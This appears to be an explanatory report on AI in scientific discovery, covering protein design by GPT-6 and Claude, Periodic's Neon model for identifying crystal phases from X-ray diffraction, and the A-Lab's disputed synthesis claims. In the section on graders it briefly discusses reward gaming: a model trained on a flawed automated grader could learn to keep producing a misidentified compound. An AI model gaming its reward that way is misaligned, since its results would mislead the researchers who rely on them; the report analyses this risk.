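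GPT-6.2's protein design results suggest that text can teach a model something useful about the physical world. らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026), a Japanese news report, quotes OpenAI as saying that the models "draw on math, physics, chemistry, and biological knowledge" to reason about shapes. But specialised models chose the amino acids for GPT-6.2's shapes and picked which designs to test, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) explains. The Chinese report also compares the result with RFdiffusion, a specialised design model whose makers reported a success rate of 19 percent in 2023. OpenAI replies that success rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen designs beforehand and on what they count as binding.

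OpenAI also tested new amino-acid sequences for parts of proteins that already bound their targets. As the table shows, success rates were much higher when the model started from a protein known to bind its target.

| Model and task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, new small proteins | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| GPT-6 models, new loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
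| GPT-6 models, altered pieces of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |
| Claude, new small proteins made with specialised models | 1,320 | 354 (27%) |

An unreleased OpenAI model reached 43.7 percent on a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a given feature, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. These designs have not been tested in a laboratory. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) notes OpenAI's warnings that memorised answers may have helped on some of its computer tests, and that the models are still weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence.

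The last row of the table comes from an Anthropic paper, *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Claude models received a budget, a list of targets and 16,000 words of instructions. Claude then researched the targets, installed open-source protein models and chose 30 designs for each target, with no human help on design decisions. Designs bound to 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. For one target from a recent open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in the competition.

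This is good evidence that a general model with tools can do useful science, but weaker evidence that the model learned physics from text. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude's achievement was coordinating specialised models that protein designers already use. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, gives most of the credit to one of those models, the new folding model ESMFold2, which Claude was instructed to use for scoring designs.

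Those specialised models depend on laboratory work. Fedus says that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, succeeded because biologists had spent decades measuring those structures. Anthropic also used a public set of 3,532 tested designs to choose its scoring method. Only 391 of them had bound, so the set contained more than 3,000 negative results.

Protein design therefore shows how far a general model can get in a field with an unusually good experimental record, but it is much weaker evidence about fields without one. Superconductivity has plenty of datasets too, but Cubuk says they are so noisy that training on them usually doesn't help.

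## What laboratory data adds, and what the first results show

Periodic hopes to avoid the noise in published data by making and measuring materials itself. In October 2025 the robots in its laboratory in Menlo Park, California, were not yet fully working. By September 2026 the laboratory could run day and night, according to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026). That month the company announced Periodic Neon, its first model trained on the laboratory's results.

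### One turn of the loop

Periodic runs its experiments in a cycle, according to 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The company predicts which material would be stable and useful, predicts how to make it, and then works out what it has actually made. It uses the answer to correct its predictions before the next round.

AI models are already fairly good at the first step, at least on a computer. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven general-purpose models on finding electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which chipmakers need to stack chips. All seven models found new materials that calculations predicted to be stable, and GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of four per run. But only one candidate across all the models had a plausible recipe.

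The remaining steps are easiest to follow at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which Cubuk co-wrote, describes 17 days of the lab's work. For each target, a model trained on published recipes chose ingredients that had worked for similar compounds, and a second model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. Software then estimated how much of each compound the sample contained. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program looked for a better recipe.

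One target was an oxide of calcium, iron and phosphorus. The first recipe produced two intermediate compounds that would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom by reacting further, so the reaction stalled. The program found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which would release almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

Failures also exposed mistakes in the simulations. Every attempt to make one oxide of lanthanum and manganese produced a different, well-known one, which the calculations had wrongly predicted to be highly unstable.

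Even so, most of the A-Lab's successes relied on text. By the paper's corrected count, the lab made 36 compounds, 30 of them from recipes based on the literature. It made the other six by learning from its own experiments.

Periodic also uses the results to train a language model, adding them to the scientific papers and code in its mid-training data. 网易 reports that this data is doubling in size every month, but that rate means little without knowing the starting size and how much of the growth comes from experiments.

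Periodic also had to learn how to record an experiment. Fedus said on his October podcast that a file of twenty-year-old simulation results would be almost useless to him, because he wouldn't know what the physicists were trying to do or whether it had worked. The company therefore wants the hypothesis and procedure recorded along with the measurements. 机器之心 reports that Periodic first had scientists wear GoPro cameras in the laboratory, which they didn't much like, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

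### Identifying what came out of the furnace

The A-Lab and Periodic both identify their products by X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers, and each layer reflects a small part of an X-ray beam. At most angles the reflections cancel out. They reinforce each other, and produce a bright peak, only when

n × λ = 2 × d × sin θ

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle between the beam and the layers, and n is a whole number. With a common X-ray source (λ = 0.154 nanometres) and layers 0.2 nanometres apart, the first peak is at 22.6 degrees. If the layers were 1 percent further apart, it would move by about a quarter of a degree. A crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a whole pattern of peaks, which works rather like a fingerprint.

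A pure sample of a known compound is usually easy to identify. But a furnace often produces a mixture of the target, leftover ingredients and by-products. Chemists call each distinct crystalline substance in the mixture a phase. Five phases with twenty strong peaks each would put a hundred peaks on one chart, where some overlap and others disappear into the background. An analyst has to guess which phases are present, calculate their combined pattern and adjust the amounts until the pattern matches the measurement. More than one combination may fit, so the analyst also considers what went into the furnace and which reactions are plausible. Periodic says a difficult sample can take an expert several hours.

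### Periodic Neon

Periodic trained Neon to do this job, starting from Kimi K2.6, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Periodic mid-trained the model on papers, code and laboratory data, then applied reinforcement learning using its own experiments. At its peak, the training used about 1,300 Nvidia H200 chips. Neon also has software tools for looking up the conditions of an experiment, searching crystal databases and analysing diffraction patterns.

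网易 contrasts the 1,300 chips with the more than 100,000 used for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is unfair to Astra, which is a general-purpose model, and it leaves out the computing power Moonshot had already used to train Kimi. Neon's broad knowledge presumably still comes from Kimi's training text.

The company tested Neon on FrontierXRD, a set of 134 real samples from difficult experiments. The complex samples with an accepted answer contained about five phases on average. Neon succeeded on 55.3 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the original Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5.1 reached about 40 percent with the same tools. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra also did worse than Neon, but gives no score. Neon cost a little over $4 per sample and Astra a little over $7.

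With so few samples, some of the difference could be luck. The standard error of a success rate p on n samples is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which is 4.3 percentage points for Neon. If the samples are typical of the laboratory's difficult cases, Neon's true success rate is probably between 47 and 64 percent. Its lead of about 15 points over Fable has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably real, but it could be small. If Astra came within 12 points of Neon, the test could not reliably tell which was better. (These margins are probably a little too wide. Neither 55.3 nor 2.7 percent of 134 is a whole number of samples, so Periodic may have averaged several attempts at each one. The models also took the same test, which usually makes a comparison more precise.) The improvement over Kimi K2.6 is far too large to be luck.

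### What made Neon better

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from laboratory data, because Periodic also trained Neon on extra papers and code and used reinforcement learning on the task. To isolate the effect of the laboratory data, the company could train a second copy of Kimi K2.6 the same way but without any experimental results, and compare it with Neon. The published scores don't include such a comparison.

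The tools made a large difference too. At a similar cost per sample, Periodic's own tools gave 3.8 times the success rate of a set-up based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and standard diffraction software. Neon outperformed Fable by a factor of about 1.4 when both used Periodic's tools. For someone who already has a leading model, better software may therefore be worth more than a new model trained on laboratory data. Periodic did find that reinforcement learning worked better after mid-training, which suggests that the extra scientific material helped, but that material included papers as well as experiments.

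The benchmark also favored Neon. FrontierXRD comes from Periodic, and Neon was trained on data from the same laboratory, so it probably learned the quirks of the instruments and the habits of the chemists there. By Fedus's own reasoning, a model should do best on problems close to its training distribution. Periodic partly addressed this by testing 198 more samples from chemical systems (combinations of elements) that it had kept out of the training data, and Neon again beat the leading general models. However, the company says these samples were easier, and although the test shows that Neon can handle new chemistry, it doesn't show whether Neon can handle another laboratory's data. No outside group has tested Neon.

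The results are still good evidence for a modest version of Fedus's argument. A company with relatively little computing power took an open model that almost always failed at a real laboratory task and made it better at it than the leading general models. But the results don't yet show that experimental data was the reason.

### Whether nature is a reliable grader

Fedus wants experiments to serve as a reward function that a model can't game. A model can't change what a powder does by writing persuasively about it. But the score the model receives is based on an instrument's readings and somebody's interpretation of them, and either can be wrong.

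The A-Lab ran into this problem. Its 2023 paper originally reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds, and presented them as new. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that none was a new material. They argued that automated analysis of diffraction patterns was not yet reliable, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known compounds.

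Much of the disagreement was about disorder. The calculations behind the targets give every element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In a real crystal, two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, sometimes differing only in a few weak peaks. A laboratory can therefore set out to make a new ordered compound, get a known disordered one and count it as a success.

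In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They said "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They also analysed the other 40 diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They confirmed the software's conclusion in 36 cases but could not settle the other four with X-rays alone. In the corrected paper, they count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the correction answers the objection about identification better than the objection about novelty.

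*Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, still gives the original figures of 41 compounds from 58 targets. The literature used to train a model will contain both versions, which is a small example of the problem Fedus sees in published results.

A grader that is right in 36 cases out of 40 might be good enough for many kinds of training, but if the software mistakes a certain known compound for a new one, a model trained on its scores could learn to keep producing that compound. There was little opportunity for this at the A-Lab, which ran only 353 recipes and did not train a language model on the scores. There would be much more at a company that trained a model on many thousands of experiments. Using Neon as the grader wouldn't solve the problem, because it fails on almost half of the difficult samples.

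Measuring a material's useful properties helps, because a superconductor should lose its electrical resistance and expel magnetic fields whatever its exact structure. But a single measurement can still mislead. In 2023 a South Korean team announced that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature, partly because its resistance dropped suddenly. Other groups traced the drop to copper sulphide, an impurity in the samples. Several independent measurements are much less likely to mislead than one, but they make each experiment slower and more expensive.

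### Speed and cost

The A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day. At that rate, it would have needed almost five years to test the 36,000 mixtures in OpenAI's protein-production project. Liquids are much easier for robots to handle than powders, which differ in density, hardness and how well they flow, and often need grinding before they react. Other automated laboratories are faster at simpler jobs. One can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day.

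Some researchers think self-driving labs are too slow. Chad Mirkin's group at Northwestern University makes "megalibraries", chips that each hold a huge number of tiny samples with different compositions. Jarod Beights, a graduate student in the group, told ScienceBlog that by comparison "self-driving labs are basically crawling" and can't compete at generating training data. Beights is promoting a rival method, and tiny particles may not behave like the bulk material a manufacturer needs. The A-Lab makes several grams at a time, enough to test in a device. Still, if AI needs huge numbers of measurements, robots that copy a human chemist's work may not be the best way to get them.

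Periodic can reduce the delay by training on old experiments while new ones are running, so its chips don't have to stand idle. But training repeatedly on the same results has limits, as it does with text. Neon's cost of $4 per sample covers only the analysis, not the ingredients, furnace time or staff.

An experiment may also produce gigabytes of data but very little new knowledge. The A-Lab identified 88 distinct reactions between pairs of substances in 353 experiments, or about one for every four experiments. Knowing these reactions was still valuable because, when several recipes led to the same intermediates, the laboratory could skip the ones whose outcome it already knew. This cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80 percent.

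### How far the lessons carry over

Some laboratory knowledge applies well beyond the experiment that produced it. The A-Lab failed to make one compound because an ingredient, ammonium phosphate, evaporates above 450 degrees. The same ingredient worked in other recipes, where it reacted with something else before it got that hot. A model that learned this fact could apply it to any recipe that includes ammonium phosphate. The fact would not help with proteins or with materials that chemists make by other methods.

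Periodic's commercial work suggests that transfer is limited even within materials science. The company is helping an unnamed semiconductor manufacturer with chips that overheat, and DeepTech深科技 reports that it is training a custom agent to analyse that customer's experiments. If knowledge from the Menlo Park laboratory carried over easily, the customer would have less need for its own agent. Fedus might reply that this supports his argument, because each new field needs its own data. But laboratory costs would then rise with the number of fields, whereas the same internet text can be used for all of them.

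Government laboratories, as well as start-ups, can produce this data. Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Ames National Laboratory found that a technique they developed for growing crystals can also map the conditions under which materials form, as AZoM's *Novel Crystal Growth Protocol Challenges Super Intelligence Material Models* (2026) reports. Such maps could include conditions that don't work, which published recipes usually leave out.

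### More data than people could interpret

Soon after Fedus's team set up its first small laboratory, his scientists and engineers told him they couldn't make sense of so much data and needed help, which he had not expected. Maini had written that automation "effectively removes the bottleneck imposed by human involvement" in some kinds of research, but at Periodic it moved the bottleneck from running experiments to understanding them.

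This complicates the company's claim that AI lacks data more than intelligence, because for a time the opposite was true inside the laboratory. It also explains why Periodic's first model analyses X-ray patterns rather than trying to invent superconductors. If Neon can do in an hour what takes an expert several hours, the laboratory can learn from more of its experiments, provided that somebody catches the mistakes.

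But identifying materials is different from discovering them, since a chemist could correctly name every compound in a sample and find that all were already known and none was useful. Periodic says it is now extending Neon to planning experiments, designing recipes and deciding what to try next. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced a new superconductor or magnet. That is only weak evidence against its approach, because its automated laboratory has been fully running for about a year at most, and physicists have been looking for better superconductors for decades.
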